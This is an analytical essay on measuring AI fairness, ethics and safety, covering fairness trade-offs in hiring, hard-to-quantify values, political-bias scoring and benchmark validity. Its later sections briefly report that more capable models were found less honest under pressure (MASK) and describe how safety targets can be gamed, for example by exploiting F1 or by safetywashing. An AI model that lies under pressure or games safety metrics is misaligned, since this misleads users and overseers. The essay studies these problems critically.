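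The 1978 hiring guidelines accepted three kinds of evidence that a procedure is valid: that it predicts job performance, that its content represents the work, or that it measures a characteristic important to the job. These checks on construct validity and related properties help only if the evidence of good performance is itself fair. A study that relied on the same managers' ratings would repeat the managers' mistakes.

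### Choosing one measure

One response to the theorems is that a fairness target is a moral choice that someone has to make openly. Neither paper recommends a particular measure. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. In the lecture slides *Responsible Artificial Intelligence & the role of measurement*, Raghavan similarly concludes from the theorem that metrics need normative values and cannot make disparities disappear.

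There are good reasons to care about each measure. Equal precision means that selected people from both groups are equally likely to be qualified, which removes an incentive for managers to treat them differently. Equal miss rates protect qualified applicants. Equal selection rates may appeal to someone who thinks the groups differ in qualifications because of earlier injustice, such as worse schools, and that employers should help correct it.

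How much a gap matters also depends on what the decision does to people. A false positive in hiring gives an unqualified person an opportunity, while one in court may punish someone who would not have reoffended. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which everyone rated high risk gets a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average sentences then differ by the added time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the screening tool's 15-point gap and an added year, members of one group would serve about eight weeks more on average. The same gap in hiring seems easier to defend, because qualified applicants have equal chances. A fairness target designed for courts may therefore be a poor one for employers.

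This response still allows a single hard target. The company could require miss rates within a few points of each other and block any tool that fails. But it would have to explain why it chose to protect qualified applicants, and accept an impact ratio that other people consider unfair.

A hard target for the impact ratio also carries a legal risk in the United States. In NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, criticises companies that gave managers financial incentives to hit diversity targets. She argues that a company acts unlawfully if demographic data motivates its hiring decisions even in part. On that view, a company that selected 200 more people from group B to reach 0.8 would be discriminating against group A. Raghavan describes a less direct method, in which the developer removes the inputs that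 contribute to the gap, trains the model and tests it for disparate impact. This method applies the same tool to everyone, but the gap still motivates the change, so it may not satisfy Lucas either.

### Allowing small differences

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) argues that people overstate the importance of the impossibility theorems, because practitioners seldom need rates to be exactly equal. If a difference of a few percentage points is acceptable, a tool may be able to satisfy several measures at once.

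The algebra is simplest with accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, in place of precision. Bell and colleagues calculate that, for a margin m and a difference d between base rates, the share of possible combinations of false positive rate and miss rate that fit within the margin is 4(m/d) − 4(m/d)². With a 5-point margin, every combination fits at a base-rate difference of 10 points, 75% fit at 20 points and 56% at 30 points. These figures are less encouraging than they look, because the combinations include tools that are wrong most of the time and because an employer with few jobs to fill cares more about precision than accuracy.

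For precision, Bell and colleagues found no such formula and relied on computer searches. They examined 32 combinations of a prediction task and a personal attribute, such as sex or race, using five real datasets that covered school examinations, loans, diabetes and a large US population survey. In 29 of the combinations, the three measures could be nearly equal for at least one number of selections. They suggest that a 5-point margin is workable when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes up to 20, but they are unsure how well this generalises. In one of the three failures, from a Ukrainian examination dataset, the base rates differed by only 6.4 points, but both were low. Solutions were easier to find when base rates were close to 50%.

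These searches were also easier than a real tool's task. The program used everyone's actual outcome to look for a group of people whose selection would satisfy the measures, whereas a hiring tool has to select people before their outcomes are known. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding a suitable model is a separate problem, so their result shows that a fair selection usually exists in these datasets, but not that a company could make it.

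The screening example has a base-rate difference of 30 points, which is beyond their guidance. The company could still bring the false positive rates within 5 points of each other while keeping precision and miss rates equal across groups. To do so, it would have to either build a much better tool, with a precision of about 92% instead of 80%, or keep the present precision and select far fewer people, so that the tool missed about 73% of qualified applicants in each group. Bell and colleagues also found that selecting fewer people can make the measures easier to reconcile. This may suit a company with few vacancies, but it doesn't benefit the rejected applicants.

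Kleinberg and colleagues had also considered approximate fairness, and proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since base rates 10 points apart may well count as nearly equal when the margin is 5 points.

A target based on approximate satisfaction sets a permitted range for each of several measures instead of one number. This is a reasonable form for a hard target where base rates are similar. Somebody still has to choose the margin, and Bell and colleagues advise doing so in advance with experts and the people affected. Their three measures also leave out the impact ratio. If the company used the whole 5-point margin on precision and miss rate in group B's favour and left group A unchanged, the ratio would rise only from 0.4 to about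 0.45. Checking combinations of attributes, such as race and sex together, usually makes the target harder to meet, because the largest difference in base rates can only stay the same or grow.

### Keeping measures that conflict

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, argue that developers should keep conflicting measures and treat the conflict as useful. They give three reasons. People disagree about what fairness is, and dropping a measure excludes the people whose view it represents. A concept like fairness has no single definition, so several measures capture more of it than one. And a model trained to satisfy conflicting objectives is less likely to exploit the quirks of any one of them.

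The third reason is a claim about how models behave, so experiments can test it. Some of Dai and Xiao's evidence comes from image models that learn two tasks at once. On one benchmark, a method for handling conflicts between the tasks improved a standard score for labelling the parts of a scene by 2.3 percentage points and reduced errors in estimating distance. They also cite a medical imaging model that, after its developers added privacy protection, did 2% worse on its own hospital's test data but 5% better on another hospital's. These results make the idea plausible, but neither involved conflicting definitions of fairness.

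The case for keeping several measures is stronger for evaluation. A company could hide the 15-point gap in false positive rates by reporting only precision, or hide a fall in precision by reporting only the impact ratio. Reporting several figures makes this harder. Dai and Xiao also propose a "Metric Provenance Sheet", which would record what each measure captures, its limitations, and whose values it reflects or omits. For the screening tool, the sheet could include the fact that the miss rate depends on managers' ratings.

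Dai and Xiao argue, citing Bell and colleagues, that regulators don't need a single clear standard because they could require several measures to fall within set ranges. The proposal has the same limits as the study by Bell and colleagues, which used five datasets, not the 18 that Dai and Xiao report. Dai and Xiao accept that a developer should choose the measure that best suits the task, but say the people affected will often disagree about which measure that is.

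How much accuracy is lost to a fairness target also depends on the measure. Dai and Xiao cite a proof by Zhao and Gordon that, if two groups have equal selection rates, their overall error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. For the screening company, the two error rates must total at least 30 percentage points, even with perfect information about every applicant. Equalising error rates can reduce accuracy much less. Dai and Xiao cite a study of several public-policy tasks in which reducing differences in miss rates led to almost no loss of precision.

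For setting targets, Dai and Xiao's position favours a hard requirement to report all the measures, with ranges for those that can be satisfied together. It is less useful for deciding whom to select, because the company can publish every figure in the table above and still have to choose 200, 320, 400 or some other number of people from group B.

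## Properties that are hard to quantify

A company that wants a fairness target has dozens of measures to choose from. It has far fewer for dignity, autonomy, responsibility and solidarity. Trust has many measures, but they may record how people feel about a system rather than whether it deserves their trust.

### What researchers have measured

*Measuring What Matters*, by Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues, searched the computing literature for ways to measure the eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues had identified. It screened 1,618 papers, most published between 2017 and August 2023, and extracted 791 measures from 257 of them.

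| Principle | Measures | Share of the 791 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46.4% |
| Transparency | 167 | 21.1% |
| Privacy | 112 | 14.2% |
| Trust | 84 | 10.6% |
| The other seven principles together | 79 | 10.0% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because 23 measures count towards more than one principle. The remaining seven principles are autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence, solidarity, dignity, sustainability and responsibility.

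A principle can have few measures without being hard to measure. Sustainability has only 17, although energy use and carbon emissions have standard units. Researchers may have worked on it less or published elsewhere. The review also covered only peer-reviewed computing papers that presented a measure as a test of one of the eleven principles, so it probably missed many safety tests and psychological questionnaires.

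Most of the measures concern the technology itself, with 57% assessing the model and 43% its output (some assess both). Only a quarter assess how users interact with the output, but this group includes every measure of dignity, solidarity and autonomy. These include questionnaires that ask people whether they felt in control or felt treated as less than fully human, and counts of how often users follow an AI system's suggestions. Rismani and colleagues found no case where anyone had traced a measurement of a single component, such as the model, to harm that users later experienced.

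The literature gives little help with setting targets. Only 213 of the measures (26.9%) had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those came with any discussion of a suitable threshold. Most of the criteria concern fairness and require some kind of equality between groups. Some transparency papers state that good explanations should be "sparse" or "stable" without specifying how sparse or stable. For the other 578 measures, a company would have to decide for itself what counts as a good result.

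### Four sources of difficulty

Some properties are hard to measure because they have no clear boundary. A bank might violate an applicant's dignity by sending a humiliating letter, asking intrusive questions, ignoring a complaint or treating the person as only a credit score. These cases share no single feature, so any short list of features will miss some of the cases.

People may also disagree about what a property requires. Suppose an AI adviser steers a customer away from an expensive loan. One person thinks this respects the customer's autonomy as long as the customer can ignore the advice. Another thinks the customer must also understand the alternatives, and a third objects to any steering by a company. They would still disagree even if each wrote a precise definition.

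It is hard to set a target for trust, mainly because the right level depends on context. High trust is desirable if a system is accurate but dangerous if it is not, so a target of 80% trust could suit one product and harm the users of another. Of the 84 trust measures in the review, 81 concern the interaction between users and outputs. A developer could raise the score on a trust questionnaire by making a system sound more confident, which might lead people to rely on its mistakes.

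Responsibility belongs largely to organisations. A model cannot compensate a refused applicant or discipline a manager. Two banks could use identical models but differ greatly in how they investigate complaints and who has the authority to switch the system off, and no test of the model would reveal the difference.

One property can have several of these problems. Dignity, for example, has loose boundaries, and people disagree about what it requires. But each problem needs a different remedy. A careful definition helps with loose boundaries, while disagreement requires somebody to make a choice and defend it. Properties that depend on context need separate measures or thresholds for different uses. To assess an organisation's responsibility, a company needs evidence about the organisation, and process measures may be the best it can get.

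### Whether anyone can benchmark ethics

In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that it is impossible to build a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is. Scoring a benchmark requires correct answers, such as the label "dog" for a photograph of a dog. For a moral question, the correct answer would have to be a moral fact, which holds regardless of anyone's opinion. If there are no moral facts, the benchmark has no correct answers. Moral realists believe that such facts exist, but emotivists think that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false, and error theorists think that all such claims are false.

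LaCroix and Luccioni argue that researchers who try to measure how ethical an AI system is end up measuring something else, usually opinion. Their main example is the Moral Machine experiment, an online game that asks people what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident, such as whether to spare its passengers or pedestrians. A car that made the most popular choices would match the players' preferences, but those preferences do not establish what the car ought to do. Dilemmas like these also have no right answer, because philosophers designed them to expose conflicts between moral theories. A company could still use a high score on such a test to advertise its car as more ethical than a competitor's.

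LaCroix and Luccioni add that a benchmark would fail even if moral facts existed, because a system in the real world can meet endless unusual situations and no dataset can include them all. A self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar situation may kill someone, whereas a chess program may only lose a game. They recommend asking instead how far a system is aligned with particular values, and stating which values and whose they are.

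The argument about moral facts does not fully support its conclusion. It shows that benchmarking ethics would be impossible if moral realism were false, but LaCroix and Luccioni take no position on whether it is false. The argument therefore establishes only that researchers who claim to measure ethics are relying on a disputed assumption.

Some measures also probably don't need to match an independent fact. Quality may not be a single real feature of hospitals, yet people rate hospitals on it and use the ratings. LaCroix and Luccioni consider a similar objection, that a program can learn to recognise pictures of unicorns even though unicorns don't exist. They reply that this works because people agree about what a unicorn is, and that a moral benchmark based on agreement would measure social conventions. Their reply is fair, but it implies that conventions can be benchmarked. A company could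 choose a published code of conduct and test how often a model follows it.

The argument from unusual situations would rule out too much, because no test of driving safety or medical diagnosis covers every possible case either. The same is true of any test of LaCroix and Luccioni's own alternative, since a system that matched someone's values in every test could still depart from them in an untested situation. Rare failures are a good reason not to treat a high score as a guarantee, but the score can still be informative.

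The objection to dilemmas applies only to benchmarks that use them. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin criticise the validity of one of the most-cited tests of language models' ethics. Yet they conclude that a valid benchmark depends on a clear understanding of ethics and of how it relates to observable phenomena, which suggests they think someone could build one.

LaCroix and Luccioni's argument therefore works best as a limit on what a developer may claim. If a model follows a named ethical code in 94% of test cases, the developer can report that figure but cannot conclude that the model is 94% ethical or more ethical than a model tested against another code.

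### Representing a loosely bounded concept

Social scientists have long had to measure concepts with unclear boundaries. *A Theory of Measurement* (Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller, 2016) divides the work into three parts: defining the concept, choosing a suitable way to represent it, and writing rules for assigning values to particular cases. It takes no position on whether the concepts refer to anything real.

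Bradburn and colleagues distinguish "pinpoint" concepts, such as a mortality rate, from "Ballung" concepts, such as poverty or health. The philosopher Otto Neurath took the name from the German word for a congested urban area with ill-defined edges. A Ballung concept combines many features and often has no core that every case must share. Dignity and autonomy seem to fit this description. They describe three ways to represent such a concept, each with a drawback.

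A researcher can define a hard-to-quantify property by one precise feature and drop the rest. Epidemiologists, for example, define race by regional heritage, while geneticists define it by patterns in genetic markers. Both definitions are useful for their purpose, but results based on one do not carry over to the other. A company could define respect for autonomy as letting customers switch off recommendations. That would be easy to check, but another company's autonomy score might measure something different.

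Another option is to report several indicators side by side, as some hospital ratings do with staffing, reputation and death rates. This captures more of the concept but often doesn't produce a ranking. For example, a bank that tests three versions of an AI adviser on two indicators of autonomy might find that no version scores highest on both.

| | Version X | Version Y | Version Z |
|---|---|---|---|
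| Customers who felt in control of their decision | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| Customers who turned down a bad recommendation | 40% | 80% | 30% |

Version Z is the worst on both indicators, but the table does not show whether X or Y is better. Bradburn and colleagues think this kind of ambiguity often comes from the concept rather than from a fault in the measure. For instance, when European countries have mixed results across health indicators, there may be no fact about which population is healthier.

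The bank could instead combine the indicators into an index. With equal weights, X scores 65 and Y scores 75. But if the feeling of control gets more than two thirds of the weight, X scores higher. The survey data cannot determine the right weight, and a team that has already built X has a reason to prefer a high one.

Indexes used in medicine can be misleading. The Hamilton scale for depression gives up to four points for suicidality, up to six for insomnia and up to four for fidgeting, so a drug could improve patients' scores by helping them sleep and sit still. In a large diabetes trial, intensive control of blood sugar reduced a combined measure of bad outcomes by 12%. Most of the improvement came from fewer referrals for laser treatment of the retina, and the number of patients who lost vision did not change significantly.

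The bank can avoid weights in a target by setting a minimum for each indicator. If it required 60% on both, only Y would pass. Someone would still have to justify the choice of indicators and the two minimums, but a high score on one indicator could not make up for a low score on the other.

### Defining the concept before building the test

A company still needs a way to choose the indicators. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers should borrow a method from the social sciences, where people have measured contested concepts such as democracy and ideology for over fifty years. The method has four levels. The first is the background concept, which is everything people mean by a term. Researchers develop this into the second, a "systematized" concept, which is an explicit definition that specifies what to observe. They then build instruments, such as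 instructions for people who label text, and use them to produce measurements.

Their main example is text that demeans social groups, which is one way a language model could violate people's dignity. The researchers would first choose the groups, such as women or people with disabilities. They would then use linguistics and psychology to list patterns that make text demeaning, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. The measure would be the number of times these patterns appear in a model's replies. The researchers would decide who should count the patterns only after defining this measure. Linguists are good at recognising patterns, members of the groups have relevant experience, and online workers are cheap but may need more training.

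According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go directly from the background concept to the measurement instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, start from general definitions of a stereotype. The online workers who helped create them therefore had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a factually true generalisation counts as a stereotype. As a result, it is unclear what the scores measure.

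Writing the definition down separately also lets people who cannot read the code object to it. Members of the chosen groups might notice that the list of patterns omits common slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". Wallach and colleagues recommend further checks. If the scores almost match those from a test for hostile text, the measure may be detecting hostility in general. Demeaning text is known to cause user complaints, so if the scores fail to predict them, the definition or the instrument is flawed. Researchers should also ask what people will do with the results. A company that suppresses all the text its measure flags might block useful replies to members of these groups who want help writing about their own lives.

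Wallach and colleagues present their framework as a position and do not compare tests built with it to other tests. They accept that adopting it would take a lot of work and do not claim that better measurement will necessarily lead to better AI. The framework helps most when a property's boundaries are loose. It makes disagreements about the property's content easier to see but does not settle them. A count of demeaning phrases would also miss a bank that refuses people politely and gives them no person to talk to.

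A company could settle some of these disagreements by choosing the interpretation that best serves the concept's purpose, as Buijsman and Veluwenkamp advise. When a concept serves several purposes, they suggest splitting it. For self-driving cars, they divide responsibility into causal responsibility, which researchers could measure with incident reports and failure rates, and moral responsibility, which concerns praise and blame. They suggest that surveys about acceptable risk might help quantify moral responsibility. But as LaCroix and Luccioni would point out, people's opinions about blame don't establish who deserves it, and a survey measures only those opinions.

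The method works better for solidarity in insurance. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe work by Baumann and Loi, who start from the idea that insurance exists to spread costs over a group. That idea supports two interpretations of a fair premium. Under "risk solidarity", everyone shares all risks equally, so healthy and sick people pay the same for the same cover. Under "chance solidarity", people share costs only with others who face similar risks, so young drivers could pay more than older ones because they file more claims. An auditor could check an insurer's prices against either requirement.

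This example shows that a soft property can become measurable within one industry. But somebody first has to choose between the two interpretations, and people who disagree about what insurance is for will choose differently. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp face the same problem with fairness. Their example of a bank uses John Rawls's theory of justice, but they admit that the argument they draw on only appeals to Rawls's influence and never defends the choice. They also warn that a single measure rarely captures a concept, and that statistics about a system may not show whether an organisation uses it responsibly.

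### Whose values a measure should follow

When people disagree about a concept, one solution is to let those affected decide what the measure should include. Philosophers have proposed this for well-being and mental health. In one project, staff and beneficiaries of a British charity helped define well-being and choose the questions for measuring it. Supporters of this approach disagree about whether to ask the people being measured or the general public. One argument for asking the public is that tailoring measures to particular groups could weaken public trust in science.

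Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, objects that all these proposals rely on the untested assumption that scientists can arrive at a sound quantitative scale from many different definitions, depending on what each group values. Even physicists often needed decades or centuries to quantify a property. Projects like the charity's show that people can take part in designing a questionnaire, but they do not show that the resulting numbers form a proper scale.

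His main evidence is the history of earthquake measurement. Early scales ranked earthquakes by their effects at a particular place. The ten levels of the Rossi-Forel scale included signs such as "general panic" and "great disaster". Residents helped collect the reports, and scientists used them to map dangerous areas. But the signs did not always agree, and nobody could show that the step from level 3 to level 5 was as large as that from 7 to 9.

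In 1935 Charles Richter published a scale based on seismograph readings, which gives each earthquake one number regardless of where people feel it. Its successor, the moment scale, measures a physical property of the break in the rock. These scales are far more consistent than residents' reports, and seismologists have used them to learn about the inside of the Earth. However, they were of little use for working out which places were at risk, and in this century seismologists went back to collecting residents' reports to do that. Ohnesorge concludes that scientists who want a quantitative scale will often have to abandon the values that first made people care about the concept.

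This is a serious objection to projects that pursue both, but it matters less for most targets. Ohnesorge uses "quantification" to mean a scale on which equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the property, as with temperature. A threshold only requires that values can be ranked. A bank could require that no more than 2% of applicants report feeling humiliated, without assuming that 2% is twice as bad as 1%. The objection is stronger against a composite index, because adding points for different questions assumes that the points are comparable.

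The evidence is also a single case from a physical science. It suggests that the assumption sometimes fails, but it only weakly supports Ohnesorge's claim that the assumption fails frequently. His account of the early scales even offers some support for involving the people affected, because those scales guided useful decisions for decades without meeting his standard for quantification. For dignity, researchers might do better with a rough measure that reflects what people find degrading than with a precise measure of something else.

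### A score for political even-handedness

AI companies have begun to publish scores for at least one property that is hard to quantify, political even-handedness. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of whether chatbots treat opposing political views equally. Anthropic says that a model that argues more persuasively for one side fails to respect users' independence and does not help them form their own judgements. The company also had a political reason to publish. The Trump administration was then stepping up its campaign against what it called "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025).

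The test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair cover the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as Democratic and Republican views of healthcare. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the two replies. If a chatbot writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, it gets a low score for even-handedness. The grader also records whether replies acknowledge opposing views and whether the chatbot refuses to help.

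Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and its Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic considers the differences between the top four too small to matter.

The score seems fairly reliable. When OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the same replies, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed 85% of the time. But two graders can agree and both be wrong, so this is weak evidence that the score measures even-handedness. The two models differed most about Llama 4's replies. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

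The choice of criterion greatly affects how models compare. Llama 4 was 28 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness, but it acknowledged opposing views in 31% of its replies, compared with 35% for Sonnet. If Anthropic had made acknowledging opposing views its main measure, the two models would have looked similar.

The number measures whether a chatbot puts similar effort into a single reply to each side. It omits longer conversations and mostly ignores politics outside the United States. It gives every topic equal weight, regardless of how much voters care about it. Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate and to avoid giving unsolicited opinions, but none of the three criteria tests these directly. Two equally detailed essays could contain equally serious errors. When the evidence strongly favours one side, a chatbot that makes both cases look equally strong may mislead its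 users.

Anthropic acknowledges many of these limits, including that there is no agreed definition of political bias. It says it chose a "happy medium between comprehensiveness and achievability" because models would rarely pass a test with too many requirements. The high scores therefore partly reflect how demanding Anthropic chose to make the definition.

Anthropic trained Claude to be even-handed, then designed the test and used its own model as the main grader. However, its models did not come first, and it published the test so that others could repeat it. Anthropic also ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their companies' standing instructions, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. It has found that such instructions can noticeably affect even-handedness, so the ranking may partly reflect this difference in setup.

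A month earlier, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) had presented a different measure. As MediaPost reported, OpenAI found that its latest models' bias scores were about 30% lower than earlier models'. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all its models' live responses showed signs of political bias. That estimate is hard to compare with GPT-5's 89% on Anthropic's test, which used only political requests. Most live conversations probably have nothing to do with politics, so a model could be biased in many of its political replies and still have a very low overall rate.

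Neither company announced a threshold that its models must meet, and it is not obvious where to set one. Zero bias would be hard to use as a target, because even the reference answers did not score zero under OpenAI's strict grading rules.

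## Checking whether a measure can serve as a target

Before a company sets a threshold for a score like Anthropic's, it should check what the score measures. It can do much of this before anyone relies on the score, but some faults appear only once people have a reason to raise it. A measure that worked well in research may stop working when a product launch or someone's pay depends on it.

### Repeating the measurement

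*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) adapts the checks that social scientists and psychologists use on their measures for use in computing. A measure is reliable if similar inputs give similar results, even at different times. Many American school districts rate teachers with statistical models based on changes in their students' test scores. One such model gave a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability is very unlikely to change that much in a year.

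The developers of a British benefits system could have found a fault in it by running the same case with different dates. The system added up a claimant's wages over a month that started when the person applied, so someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits.

Jacobs and Wallach describe each measurement as the true value plus an error. If the errors are random and average out to zero, averaging many measurements brings the result closer to the true value. Averaging does not help if the errors are mostly in the same direction. Men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, for instance, and men overstate it more, so the average of a million profiles would still be too high.

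Random error matters more for a target than for a published score. Suppose exactly 80% of a bank's refused applicants understand the decision, and the bank surveys 100 of them. About one survey in eight will give a result below 76% by chance. If the threshold is 80%, the bank will miss it in about 44% of surveys. Surveying 400 people would halve the typical error, but a bank exactly at the threshold would still miss it almost half the time. The bank therefore has to aim above the threshold, or whoever enforces the target has to allow a margin.

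### Seven questions about validity

A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and treat each as a matter of degree. The table applies each one to a measure they discuss.

| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Income, as a measure of social status, ranks chief executives above baristas, as most people would expect. |
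| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | COMPAS counts a new arrest as reoffending, so it includes false arrests and misses crimes without an arrest. |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other good measures of the same construct? | One teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents. |
| Discriminant validity | Does it partly capture a different construct? | A health-care score meant to reflect patients' needs also reflected their access to care. |
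| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Black and white patients with the same health-care score were not equally healthy. |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers expect of the construct? | Income mostly reproduces the link between low status and poor health, but not for wealthy students with low incomes. |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Some schools manipulated their teacher scores, and teachers taught to the test. |

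The health-care score shows why a team needs more than one of these questions. American hospitals used it to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. Its developers assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would have the highest future costs, which they predicted from past costs. But Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than equally sick white patients. Only 18% of the patients that one such model selected were Black. Accuracy on new data, the usual test in computer science, would not have revealed the problem, because the model could have predicted costs perfectly and still chosen the wrong people.

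Agreement between measures can also mislead. COMPAS would probably agree with other tools that count arrests, because they share its fault. A bank would learn little from comparing its survey with another that used the same questions. It would learn more from checking whether applicants who could name the reason for their refusal were more likely to succeed when they reapplied.

Jacobs and Wallach chose their examples from failures that other people had already exposed. The examples show that these questions can explain a failure, but not how often asking them in advance would have prevented one. The questions also don't include a threshold for passing, so somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough, given the consequences attached to the target.

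### How existing measures do

Many developers publish measures without much of this evidence. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025), a different paper from the review of 791 measures with the same title, 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Just over half (53.4%) gave evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. For the other 84%, readers cannot easily tell whether a two-point lead is real or due to chance.

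The 53.4% is probably too high, because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design was closer to what users want. The percentages are also approximate, because two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately, with an average score of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some fairness measures have mathematical faults. In *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, Rampisela and colleagues summarise their studies of measures for recommender systems, which suggest films, jobs or scientific papers. Some measures are undefined for certain inputs because they divide by zero. Others nominally range from 0 (fairest) to 1 (least fair) but can never reach either end. If the reachable range is 0.3 to 0.6, a score of 0.5 looks average but is two thirds of the way from the best possible score to the worst. A company could never meet a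 threshold of 0.2 on this measure.

Rampisela and colleagues also found measures that stay close to 0 however unfair the recommendations are, so almost any system would meet a target based on one of them. The researchers recommend asking five questions about a new measure: which inputs make it fail, what its range is, which inputs produce the best and worst scores, how much it responds to changes, and whether it repeats an existing measure. A developer can answer most of these in an afternoon with made-up data, before considering the harder questions about what fairness means.

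Safety benchmarks have different weaknesses. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only for known risks, such as toxic language, with examples chosen in advance. For 79%, the main or only result is the share of tests passed or failed. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and 14 of those justify the levels. 38% base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Yu and colleagues treat their exact counts as indicating a trend.

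A pass rate doesn't measure how often the situation arises or how much damage a failure does. Yu and colleagues estimate these for copyright, using a model that failed 0.6% of the relevant tests. They assume that about 1% of queries are attempts to get round the model's restrictions, that about 0.2% of infringements lead to a lawsuit, and that damages average about $31,600. For a platform with 3.6 million queries a year, the expected cost is roughly $14,000. The calculation is only a rough illustration, but it shows that a target with the same maximum failure rate for every company would allow very different amounts of harm, because a platform with ten times as many queries would have ten times the expected cost at the same failure rate.

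It is also worth checking how well a useless system would score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, did this for R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model whether records of AI agents' actions are safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" answers that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

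F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is 0.527, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore 0.690, higher than that of five of the 21 real models tested. Balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on safe records and accuracy on unsafe records, gives the program 0.5, no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues do not claim that anyone has exploited this fault in F1, but a company with an F1 target could easily exploit it.

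### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety score may also rise only because models have become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this with 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then compared the ranking by capability with the ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

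| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants | −0.67 |
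| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the first three benchmarks correlated with capability about as strongly as capability tests do with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks largely track capability. A company could meet a target on such a benchmark by training a larger model, without doing any safety work, and then advertise the result as progress on safety.

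A measure can be valid even if it correlates highly with capability. More capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions, and users benefit whatever the cause. But a target for something that improves anyway gives developers no reason to do anything differently. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't prove a measure is good, since random numbers would also have one.

Sometimes a different formula is enough to separate calibration from accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with language models' accuracy, while the root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error, which shrinks as the model gives more correct answers. The Brier score is still useful for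 comparing two calibration methods on the same model, but it is misleading for comparing different models.

Later benchmarks suggest that designers can avoid the problem. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, an overlapping team, tried to separate honesty from accuracy. They gave each model a task that pressured it to state something false, such as writing a misleading press statement. They then asked the model about the same fact several times in neutral terms and treated a consistent answer as its belief. They counted a model as inaccurate if its belief was wrong, and dishonest if its statement contradicted its belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

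*PropensityBench* (2025), a test of models' tendency towards risky behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, similarly found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and capability. These are new benchmarks, so their results do not show whether the older ones still correlate with capability. The studies also define capability differently. *PropensityBench* measures it with ratings from LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the one they prefer. *Safetywashing* tested the same ratings as a safety benchmark, because many developers treat pleasing users as part of making AI safe.

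### What changes when the measure becomes a target

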